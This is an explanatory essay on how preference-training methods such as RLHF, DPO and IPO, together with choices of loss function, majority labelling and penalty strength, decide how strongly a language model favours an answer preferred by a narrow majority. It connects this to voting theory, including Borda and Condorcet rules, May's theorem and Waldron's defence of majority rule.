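# How Much a Narrow Majority Should Count When AI Is Trained on Human Preferences

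## How votes between answers become a training signal

Preference training is a stage in building a language model. People compare pairs of answers, and a training method then adjusts the model to give the preferred answers more often. The model assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a prompt, and training changes how often it gives each answer by raising or lowering these probabilities. Suppose the model gives two answers to a prompt, A and B, equally often before this training, and 51 of 100 people prefer A while 49 prefer B. How much more often should the trained model give A?

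One could argue that the model should nearly always give answer A, because A won the vote, or that it should hardly favour A, because the vote was close to a tie. The training method determines how strongly the model favours A, but engineers usually choose a method for its stability or cost.

### Votes, shares and the starting model

The training signal comes from pairwise comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, so that nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent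 of the time. Developers still collect such votes. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks. Outsiders cannot see much more than that because most developers of leading models do not release their preference pairs, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Raters for early Claude models used an eight-point scale that ran from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training from human feedback that almost everyone reduces the data to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards any information the rater recorded about how much better the chosen answer was.

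The *preference share*, p, is the fraction of people who prefer answer A to answer B for the same prompt, or equivalently the chance that a person picked at random prefers A. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average over people, counting 1 for each person who prefers A and 0 for each who does not. A data set holds only a sample of these preferences, often very few for any one pair of answers, and an observed share of 51 per cent may reflect noise, real disagreement or error.

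Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, split learning from votes into two problems: extending the votes to answers that nobody has compared, and combining the votes of people who disagree. They argue that research has concentrated almost entirely on the first. How much a 51 to 49 majority should count is a question about combining votes, and it would remain even if everyone had voted on every pair of answers.

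Preference training starts from a *reference model*, which has usually already learned from written demonstrations of good answers. The methods below all penalise the new model for moving away from the reference model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The divergence is zero when the two models coincide and positive otherwise. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a number τ, the *penalty strength*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because scores learned from votes are accurate only for answers resembling those that people judged, and because without it the model may lose its variety and give only single high-scoring answers.

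The quantity to watch is the *push*, the change in the log-odds between two answers that training produces. Write π(A) for the probability that the trained model gives A, and π_ref(A) for the reference model's probability. Then

push(A, B) = log[π(A)/π(B)] − log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)].

A push of zero leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, and a push of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7. The opening question is then how large a push a 51 per cent share should produce.

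### Three training methods

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns votes into scores and then trains on the scores. Engineers first fit a reward model, a second network that assigns each answer a number r. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical assumption published in 1952, supplies the link between votes and scores. It takes the log-odds of preferring A to B to equal the difference in their scores:

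log(p/(1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize its average score minus τ times its KL distance from the reference model. The assumption linking scores to votes always holds for a single pair of answers, since some difference in scores will match any share short of unanimity, but it can fail with three answers, because it requires log-odds to add up. If 51 per cent prefer A to B and 90 per cent prefer B to C, the assumption implies that slightly more than 90 per cent prefer A to C.

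*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same end without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They solved the RLHF problem on paper. For any given scores, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/τ), and rearranging that formula shows that r(A) − r(B) equals τ times the push. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model leaves a quantity that engineers can minimise directly on the recorded votes:

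−log σ(τ × push(chosen, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Over many votes on one pair, the minimum falls where τ times the push equals the log-odds of the share.

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) comes from Azar and colleagues, who saw a danger in log-odds: they run off to infinity as the share approaches 1. If the only three people to judge a pair all happen to choose A, DPO drives the probability of B to zero however large τ is. IPO instead minimises

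(push(chosen, rejected) − 1/(2τ))².

Training moves the push towards 1/(2τ) for each vote for A and towards −1/(2τ) for each vote for B. The total squared error is smallest at the average of these targets, (p − ½)/τ, where p is the share of votes for A. The push therefore stays finite even when the vote is unanimous, and a larger τ makes it smaller.

### The general objective

Azar and colleagues placed these methods in one family. Choose a function Ψ that never decreases as the share rises. This is the *transform*, and it turns a preference share into the quantity that training maximises. The trained model π is then the one that maximises

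average of Ψ(p(y over y′)) − τ × KL(π from π_ref),

where p(y over y′) is the share preferring y to y′. The average runs over answers y that the trained model gives and rival answers y′ from a fixed distribution μ, which stands for whatever source supplied the answers that people compared. The solution has a closed form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(g(y)/τ), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y over y′)) over the rivals y′.

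Dividing the objective by τ and combining its terms under one logarithm gives a constant minus the KL divergence of π from the distribution just given. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is that distribution. The push between A and B is therefore (g(A) − g(B))/τ.

Suppose μ draws A and B equally often. Each answer is then compared with itself half the time, which counts as a share of one half, and the push is [Ψ(p) − Ψ(1 − p)]/(2τ). The table applies this formula to the main transforms.

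| Transform | Ψ(p) | What counts | Push for A, if a share p prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 above one half, 0 below, ½ at a tie | Only which side has more than half | 1/(2τ) for any majority |
| Identity | p | The share itself | (p − ½)/τ |
| Logit | log(p/(1 − p)) | The log-odds | log(p/(1 − p))/τ |

When an answer wins 51 of 100 votes, the three transforms give pushes of 0.5/τ, 0.01/τ and 0.04/τ. Doubling Ψ has the same effect as halving τ, so the important difference between the transforms is the shape of the curve between a tie and unanimity.

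The identity transform gives IPO. The logit transform gives RLHF and DPO, though Azar and colleagues proved this only for votes that obey the Bradley-Terry model. When votes over three or more answers violate that model, RLHF and DPO still agree with each other in the ideal case, but they may no longer follow the average log-odds. Developers apply a step transform when they collect several votes on a pair and train only on the majority's choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) attributes this practice to many prominent deployments.

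Papers use β in opposite senses. Rafailov and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, so their β is the τ used here and a larger β means a smaller push. Halpern and colleagues multiply the penalty by 1/β, as do Chen, He and colleagues (2026) in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, so in their papers a larger β means a larger push. A β of 10 is therefore a τ of 10 in the DPO paper and a τ of 0.1 in Halpern and colleagues' notation.

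### Terms from voting theory

Voting theorists have argued over the same choices since the eighteenth century, and four of their terms recur in the dispute about AI training. One example can illustrate all four. Suppose 100 people rank three answers: 41 rank them A, B, C; 10 rank them A, C, B; and 49 rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 90 to 10.

The *majority margin* between two answers is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A's margin over B is 2 points, and B's margin over C is 80. The absolute margin is the same difference counted in votes, so with a million voters, A's margin over B would be 20,000 votes.

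A *Condorcet winner* is an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. Here A is the Condorcet winner, by the narrowest majority both times. Some groups of voters have no Condorcet winner. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The *Borda score* is the average share of votes an answer wins against a randomly drawn alternative. In the example A scores 51 per cent, B 69.5 and C 29.5, so B comes first although a majority prefers A to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the disagreement over such results to Condorcet, who counted how many contests a candidate wins, and Borda, who looked at the size of the wins and losses. Both approaches still have defenders. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable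 answers, and they repeat the classic complaint that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones.

*Intensity* is how much a person cares about which answer they get. The 51 people who put A first may think B is almost as good, while the 49 who put A last may find it useless. The rankings would be the same if the 51 cared a lot and the 49 barely cared. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users vote against information on the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on those votes makes the chatbot slightly better for most users but much worse for the few who needed the grant.

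If the transform is a step, g counts the contests an answer wins, so training pushes A up the most. If it is the identity, g is in effect the Borda score, and B gains the most. B also gains the most under RLHF and DPO, because scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry model rank answers by Borda score whether or not the votes obey that model, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. This all assumes that the three answers appear equally often in the comparisons. B leads because it beats C so heavily, so under IPO, A would overtake B only if C made up fewer than one in forty of the sampled answers. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that no fixed way of sampling guarantees that IPO will put the Condorcet winner first, though for any set of shares that has such a winner, some way of sampling will.

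### Why the transform is a value judgment

The transform determines how much one more vote changes the push. Suppose one of the 100 people in the opening example switches from B to A. Under the identity transform, the push grows by 0.01/τ whether A had 51 supporters before the switch or 90. Under the logit transform, the switch matters least when opinion is evenly divided and many times more when support for A is already nearly unanimous. Under the step transform, the switch has no effect unless it breaks or creates a tie.

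We cannot choose among these by counting votes, because votes only determine p, and the dispute is over what to do once p is known. An engineer may defend the logit as good statistics, because log-odds recover the differences in score if every vote is a noisy reading of one true score and the noise has the form that Bradley and Terry assumed. That defence is sound when there is one true score, but there is none where people want different things. Halpern and colleagues conclude that fitting a single score then amounts to choosing a rule for combining preferences, and that calling it estimation obscures the trade-offs between people.

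## Where the transform is chosen, and what it does to 51, 60 and 90 per cent

Developers usually choose a transform without setting out to, when they pick a loss function, decide how to record raters' votes and tune a penalty. Together, these decisions determine how far a 51 per cent majority moves the model. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review learned rules for voting, auctions and AI training, and observe that such systems often combine people's preferences without anyone examining the values involved.

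### The loss function

A loss function turns each recorded vote into a number, and training adjusts the model to make the average of these numbers as small as possible. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO, IPO and several related methods share one form. Each vote contributes

f(τ × push(chosen, rejected)),

and the methods differ only in the curve f. Tang and colleagues also proved that, in the ideal case, engineers get the same model whether they apply the curve to the language model directly, as in DPO, or use it to fit a reward model and then train on the scores.

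Suppose a share p of the votes on a pair go to A, and write t for τ × push(A, B). A vote for A contributes f(t) and a vote for B contributes f(−t), so the average loss is

p f(t) + (1 − p) f(−t).

Training pushes until t reaches the value that minimises this expression.

DPO and RLHF use the logistic loss, f(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)). The slope of the average loss is then σ(t) − p, which is zero when t = log(p/(1 − p)). This is the log-odds rule from the previous section. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives the same derivation.

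IPO uses a squared loss, f(t) = (t − 1)². The slope is 2(t − (2p − 1)), so the minimum falls at t = 2p − 1, which is the majority margin. (Tang and colleagues' penalty for this loss is twice the τ of Azar and colleagues, and with that conversion the push is (p − ½)/τ, as in the previous section.)

The hinge loss, f(t) = max(0, 1 − t), comes from SLiC, a training method published in 2023. Between t = −1 and t = 1 the average loss is 1 − (2p − 1)t, which falls as t rises whenever A has a majority. Beyond t = 1 the votes for A add no loss, but the loss from votes for B keeps growing, so the average rises. The minimum is therefore at t = 1 whether A won 51 or 90 per cent of the votes.

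With the exponential loss, f(t) = e^(−t), the minimum is where p e^(−t) equals (1 − p) e^t. There t is half the log-odds, so the exponential loss gives the logistic rule with the penalty doubled.

Tang and colleagues listed two more losses, and the same calculation covers them. The table leaves out ties and unanimous votes.

| Loss | f(t) | t at the minimum | Transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO, RLHF) | log(1 + e^(−t)) | log(p/(1 − p)) | Logit |
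| Savage | 1/(1 + e^t)² | log(p/(1 − p)) | Logit |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | Logit, with the penalty doubled |
| Squared (IPO) | (t − 1)² | 2p − 1 | Identity |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − t)² | 2p − 1 | Identity |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − t) | 1 for any majority | Step |

All six losses come from the study of classification, where a program learns to sort items into two classes. The usual goal there is to make as few errors as possible. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, so engineers minimise an easier curve instead, and any of the six works because each has its minimum on the majority's side. The size of t doesn't matter for predicting which answer wins, but in preference training it determines how often the model gives each answer.

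### Majority labels

Developers can also introduce a step before applying any loss function. If three of five raters choose A and the developer records only that A won, A's share goes from 60 per cent to 100 per cent. IPO then pushes by 1/(2τ), as it would for any other majority recorded this way. Under DPO, the log-odds of a unanimous record are infinite, so the size of the push depends on when training stops and on whatever else restrains the model.

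Halpern and colleagues report that developers who do this treat the split among raters as noise. They add that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to majority labels produces Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

Recording only the majority's choice on each pair, instead of every vote, can change which answer comes first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the raw votes puts red first. But blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. If the developer records only the majority's choices, blue has two wins, red one and green none, and the same fitting procedure puts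 blue first.

Majority labels can also make Bradley-Terry scores infinite. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the answers into two groups, someone prefers an answer in the first group to one in the second, and someone prefers an answer in the second to one in the first. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, checked this condition on CoVal, an OpenAI data set in which about 17 people rank four answers to each prompt. It held for 1,320 of the 1,399 prompts. With majority labels, the condition fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because no label goes against that answer and its score rises without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing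 their order.

The sharpness of the step depends on how many people judge each pair. Suppose 51 per cent of a large population prefer A, and developers draw a fresh panel of raters for each of many similar comparisons. The majority of a three-person panel will choose A 51.5 per cent of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel 51.9 per cent. With 101 raters the figure is about 58 per cent, and with 10,001 it is about 98 per cent. Small panels steepen the curve only a little when their labels average out over many comparisons. But if only one panel judges a question, its majority label counts the same as a unanimous vote, however close the result.

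The same thing happens with only one rater. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one vote per pair, every recorded share is 0 or 1, so the majority may be a single rater's vote. In practice, one network scores many similar prompts and cannot fit every vote separately, so single votes on similar pairs average out to something like a share. The loss function then determines how much that share counts.

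### The penalty strength

The penalty strength τ divides every push, so halving τ doubles every push. In Holliday and colleagues' formula for DPO with two answers, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ), where p/(1 − p) is the odds of the vote. They note that the default τ in the original DPO paper is 0.1, which raises the odds of the vote to the tenth power. A vote of 51 to 49 has odds of 1.04, which become 1.49, and a vote of 60 to 40 has odds of 1.5, which become about 58.

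The next table shows how often the trained model gives the majority's answer when τ is 0.1 and there are only two possible answers, each of which the reference model gave half the time.

| Transform | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Identity (IPO) | 52.5% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Logit (DPO, RLHF) | 59.9% | 98.3% | almost 100% |

A step transform turns the near tie into a near certainty. If two of the 100 people changed their minds, the model would go from giving A 99.3 per cent of the time to 0.7 per cent. The identity transform leaves the near tie almost as it was. The logit transform falls between the two at 51 per cent, but at 60 per cent it is almost as decisive as the step.

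These figures depend heavily on τ. If τ is 1, DPO gives A 51, 60 or 90 per cent of the time, exactly as often as people prefer it. If τ is 0.01, DPO gives A 98.2 per cent of the time after a 51 to 49 vote. An engineer who lowers the penalty to improve a benchmark score can therefore make the model give one answer almost every time after a near tie, without changing the loss function or the votes. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about reward models, that a small gap in scores can shift a large amount of probability when the penalty is weak.

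The equal start also matters, and real models seldom have one. For one CoVal prompt, Holliday and colleagues found that the language model Qwen2.5-7B divided almost all its probability between two of the four answers, 95.6 per cent to 4.4. Suppose 51 per cent of people preferred the less likely answer. With τ at 0.1, and ignoring the other two answers, the step transform would raise that answer's probability from 4.4 to 87 per cent. The logit would raise it to 6.4 per cent, and the identity to 4.8. If the reference model already favours one answer, a narrow majority against it has almost no effect unless the transform is a step or the penalty is very weak.

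### Comparing the rules on one scale

In the table, DPO appears to treat a 51 per cent majority much more generously than IPO does, mostly because the same number is used for τ in both methods even though they measure it in different units. A fairer comparison sets each method's penalty so that all the methods push equally hard at one share, then compares them at other shares. The table below sets them equal at 75 per cent and gives each push as a multiple of the push there.

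| Share preferring A | Step | Identity | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

When the two transforms are scaled to push equally at 75 per cent, the identity's push at 51 per cent is 4.0 per cent of that amount and the logit's is 3.6 per cent, so the logit is slightly gentler. They differ more near unanimity. At 99 per cent, the logit's push is 4.2 times its push at 75, while the identity's is only about twice. DPO (logit) with τ at 0.1 has the same push at 75 per cent as IPO (identity) with τ at about 0.023. After a 51 to 49 vote, DPO then gives the majority's answer 59.9 per cent of the time and IPO 60.8 per cent.

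The two agree near a tie because the log-odds curve is almost straight there: log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ 4(p − ½) when p is near one half. Tang and colleagues derived a more general version of this by expanding the loss f around a push of zero, where training starts, and keeping the first two terms after the constant. One term raises the probability of preferred answers, and the other penalises the square of the push. While the model has not moved far, any smooth loss therefore behaves like the squared loss with its penalty multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. That factor is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss. The approximation fails for the hinge loss, which has a corner, and for any loss once the push is large.

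The choice between DPO and IPO makes little difference to narrow majorities when their penalties are comparable. It mostly affects how much further the model is pushed when 99 per cent agree than when 90 per cent do. At 51 per cent, a step function pushes about 25 times as hard as either of them, and it usually comes from majority labelling. How the developer recorded the votes and how weak the penalty was therefore matter more than the loss function in determining whether a model treats close votes as settled.

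### Why DPO and IPO rank answers the same way

With three or more answers, a training method also determines which answer gains the most. DPO and IPO both rank answers by Borda score if each answer is free to take any score and the developer draws both answers in every comparison independently from the same distribution.

For the logistic loss the proof goes as follows. Write r(y) for the score of answer y, which is τ times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), up to a constant. The loss is the average of −p(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs of answers y and z. At the minimum, a small change in the score of y cannot reduce the loss, so the slope with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives

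average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of p(y over z).

The left side is the share of contests that y should win according to the fitted scores, and the right side is the share it actually wins, which is its Borda score. Define F(t) as the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). The rivals z come from the same distribution for every y, so F does not depend on y, and the equation becomes F(r(y)) = Borda(y). F always increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher r.

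The squared loss is simpler. Setting its slope to zero gives

r(y) − average score = 2 × Borda(y) − 1.

The scores are now a linear function of the Borda scores. DPO ranks the answers in the same order but spaces their scores differently. It has no such formula when there are three or more answers, and Chen and colleagues could characterise its solution only by the condition that the slope is zero.

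In the previous section's example, A beat B and C by 51 to 49, B beat C by 90 to 10, and B had the highest Borda score. Solving the equations numerically gives Bradley-Terry scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.62 for C. These scores imply that 63 per cent of people prefer B to A, when in fact 49 per cent do. If the model starts with the three answers equally likely and τ is 0.1, DPO makes it give B 99.5 per cent of the time. IPO with the same τ favours B less strongly, and the model gives B 73.5 per cent of the time, A 21.4 and C 5.1. Reducing τ to 0.025 raises IPO's figure for B to 99.3 per cent. A step transform with τ at 0.1 favours A instead, and the model gives A 96.4 per cent of the time.

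The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the shares obey the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues proved in 2009 that the fitted scores and the Borda count agree for any set of complete rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the result to RLHF, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) applies it to DPO.

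Its conditions are fairly strict. The reward model must be free to give any answer any score, which it can't do if its form is limited. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model whose scores are a linear function of an answer's features cannot in general reproduce the Borda ranking. Large networks are far more flexible, but they still have to score similar answers similarly.

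The condition on sampling is also easy to break. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a voting cycle to show that the scores RLHF learns depend on which comparisons the data contain. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The fitted scores put A first if the data compare only A with B and B with C, but they put B first if the data compare only B with C and C with A, even though people's preferences are the same.

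Even when the condition holds, the ranking depends on what the distribution contains. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and that these near-copies can change the fitted scores. If the developer above sampled ten paraphrases of C instead of one, B's Borda score would rise from 69.5 to about 86 per cent, while A's would stay at 51.

The agreement between DPO and IPO also does not extend to every loss function in the earlier table. The hinge loss is a step when there are two answers, but it does not follow Copeland's rule in the example with A, B and C. Minimising the average hinge loss there gives A and B the same score, with C one unit below. An, Nakshbandi and Du class the hinge loss as "Borda-like", but Borda's rule puts B clearly ahead of A. They had to design a new loss to get Copeland's rule from the loss rather than from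 the labels. It levels off once an answer is clearly winning, and it penalises the square of the score gap because any majority would otherwise drive the gap to infinity. They also built a loss for Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes.

DPO's pushes follow the same order as Borda's, but DPO does not behave like a Borda rule in every respect. Holliday and colleagues found that under DPO, adding a voter who ranks an answer first can make the model less likely to give that answer. This could never happen if every vote added a fixed amount to the push in proportion to Borda points. In one case built from real CoVal rankings, with Mistral Nemo as the reference model and τ at 0.1, a new voter who put an answer first cut its probability from 87 to 27 per cent. The new ballot also changes the scores of the other answers, and the tenth power magnifies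 the changes.

Holliday and colleagues found such reversals, or their mirror image for answers ranked last, in about 14 to 20 per cent of prompts where a single voter could shift a probability by at least one percentage point. The reversals were negligible when the model started with all answers equally likely. When the researchers trained Qwen and Mistral models with DPO on CoVal rankings, the resulting probabilities matched the formula closely, including the reversals. This is good evidence that the formulas in this section describe what training does to a small set of answers, but not evidence of how the effect spreads to answers that nobody ranked.

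### Experiments that compare loss functions

Tang and colleagues compared the six losses in the table on a summarisation task, using a public set of human preferences. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement, and a separate language model as a fixed opponent. For each loss they tried a range of penalties from very weak to very strong, trained for 20,000 steps, and every 2,000 steps measured how often the model's summaries beat the opponent's.

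With every loss, the win rate rose as the model moved away from the reference model, then fell when it moved too far. The best win rates were similar across losses and came at similar distances from the reference model. The best penalty was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for the others. In a second test, Google's PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries against those of the reference model. The losses again performed about equally well at their best, and Tang and colleagues concluded that choosing the right penalty mattered more than choosing the loss.

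A more recent comparison reached a similar result for DPO and IPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods separately, trying at least six penalties and four learning rates for each. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare 500 of its summaries with reference summaries. The DPO model's summaries won 91.2 per cent of the comparisons and the IPO model's won 91.4. On ArenaHard, a test of following difficult instructions, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 19.0 with DPO and 19.1 with IPO, a difference well within the margin of error.

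Gorbatovski and colleagues found one design choice that mattered for the larger model. Methods that train on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, as DPO and IPO do, generally beat methods that raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. That difference doesn't affect how much a majority should count.

The rescaling argument helps to explain why DPO and IPO perform about equally well. Tuning each method's penalty for the best score tends to cancel the difference in units, leaving only a difference in shape, which is small except near unanimity. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. If they had split in the same proportion on every pair, that rate would correspond to a majority share of about 84 per cent. At that share, the push on the rescaled table is 1.4 for the identity transform and 1.5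 for the logit.

We cannot learn from these experiments how much a narrow majority ought to count, because they are scored by win rate, which already assumes an answer. A win rate is an average of preference shares, so it gives a 51 per cent win only slightly more credit than a 49 per cent loss. The identity transform counts votes in the same way, and a model that maximised its average win rate against a fixed opponent would be maximising IPO's objective without the penalty. One could instead count the prompts on which most people prefer the model's answer, which would amount to using a step function as the transform. Choosing between the two measures therefore requires already having decided whether any majority should prevail or a close vote is nearly a tie.

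Both studies also used a single model to judge which answer was better, so the scores contain no record of people disagreeing. Nor do people's values often conflict over a summary of a Reddit post. A model could do equally well on these tests whether it gave the majority's view on a contested question 53 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

The experiments show that a developer can choose between IPO and DPO on grounds of value and lose little measured quality either way. Neither study compared majority labels with raw votes, though that choice makes the largest difference at 51 per cent.

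## The view that any majority should prevail

A majoritarian would say that a model should give answer A if more people prefer A than B, however small the majority. Most elections work this way, and a candidate with 51 per cent of the vote wins the office. In *Which Majority Should Rule?*, Wodak notes that majority rule has dominated democratic theory since Aristotle, and quotes James Madison, who called it "the vital principle of republican government".

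### May's theorem

*A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) gives the best-known formal argument for this view. It proves that, for choices between two options, only simple majority voting meets four conditions. Each voter contributes 1 for preferring A, −1 for preferring B or 0 for being indifferent, and a rule turns these numbers into a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the conditions and gives an example, for each condition, of a rule that violates only that condition.

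| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Every combination of votes has exactly one result | A tie adopts both options |
| Egalitarian | The result stays the same if voters exchange votes | One person's vote counts twice |
| Neutral | If every voter reverses, the result reverses | A needs two thirds of the votes, and otherwise B wins |
| Positively responsive | If A is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards A, A wins | Only a unanimous vote wins, and anything else is a tie |

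To prove the theorem, suppose A and B have equal numbers of votes and the rule picks A. If every voter reverses, a neutral rule must pick B. But the totals are the same, and an egalitarian rule depends only on the totals, so it must still pick A. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. If one voter then moves towards A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and further votes for A do not change that. By neutrality, the same holds for B. A lead of one vote is enough to win, so the theorem applies equally to majorities of 51 and 90 per cent.

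According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, supermajority rules can go wrong in two ways. If one option needs two thirds of the vote and the other wins by default, the rule is not neutral. If both options need two thirds and the result is otherwise a tie, the rule is not positively responsive. A default can still be justified, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

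Preference training also has a default, because the penalty favours whatever the reference model already does. On one CoVal prompt, Qwen2.5-7B split its probability 95.6 to 4.4 between two answers. With τ set to 0.1 and a step transform, the trained model gives the less likely answer more than half the time if any majority prefers it. That answer needs 57.6 per cent of the vote under the logit transform and 80.8 per cent under the identity transform. A majoritarian can fairly complain that the last two thresholds are supermajority rules that nobody chose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* makes a related complaint, that the penalty leaves a model between the voters' favourite and a pretrained model that may not reflect anyone's values.

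May's theorem assumes that the result must be a win, a loss or a tie, whereas a push can be any size, so the theorem does not determine how hard to push. The step, identity and logit transforms all count voters equally, reverse the push if everyone reverses their vote, and push towards the majority's answer. If we take positive responsiveness to require that every extra vote increase the push, only the identity and logit transforms satisfy it.

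A majoritarian must therefore also assume that the model should settle on one answer. One reason to accept this is that each user gets a single reply, so a model that gives answer A 52.5 per cent of the time gives the other 47.5 per cent of users an answer that most people like less.

### Defences of bare majorities

A common defence of bare majority rule is that any other rule gives some voters more power than others. *Majority Rule*, an encyclopedia article, reports the argument that any other rule lets a minority block the majority and so, in a sense, rule. If a proposal needs more than two thirds of 100 votes, 34 people can block the other 66, so a vote against the proposal counts about twice as much as a vote for it.

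The legal theorist Hans Kelsen defended majority rule on the grounds of freedom. He argued that people are freer when the group's decision matches their own will, and concluded in *Les fondations de la democratie* that majority rule, rather than unanimity or a supermajority rule, maximises the number of people in that position. The Rae–Taylor theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a similar result about expected benefit. If each voter is equally likely in advance to prefer either option, and gains one unit when the decision goes their way, majority rule gives every voter the highest expected gain.

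We can apply this reasoning directly to a model. If a share p of people prefer A and the model gives A a fraction x of the time, the share of people who get the answer they prefer is, on average,

xp + (1 − x)(1 − p).

When more than half of people prefer A, a model satisfies more people on average the more often it gives A, so it should always give A. But the benefit is tiny when the vote is close. At 51 per cent, a model that always gives A satisfies 51 people in 100, one that gives A 52.5 per cent of the time satisfies an average of 50.05, and one that always gives B satisfies 49. The argument assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

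In *Five to Four* (2014), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron examines the hardest case for bare majorities, the five-to-four decisions of the US Supreme Court. He looks for a feature of the procedure that would let the losing side accept such a decision while still thinking it wrong.

Waldron argues that efficiency can't justify majority decision, because tossing a coin would be quicker. He also doubts that an appeal to accuracy can reassure the losers, though he accepts the arithmetic behind it. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them. If three jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, for example, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. But if five experts disagree with four, an outsider has little reason to think the four are the ones who made a mistake, and people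 who lose a case about abortion don't believe that the judges who voted against them were likely to be right.

Waldron thinks fairness is the best defence of majority voting. Majority voting reaches a decision, favours neither option, and gives every vote equal weight and as much weight as possible. These properties are close to May's conditions, and Waldron finds them persuasive for citizens, who have a basic claim to political equality. He finds them less persuasive for judges, since it isn't obvious why nine officials of different experience and ability should count equally. He finds no decisive argument for letting a bare majority of judges decide a case.

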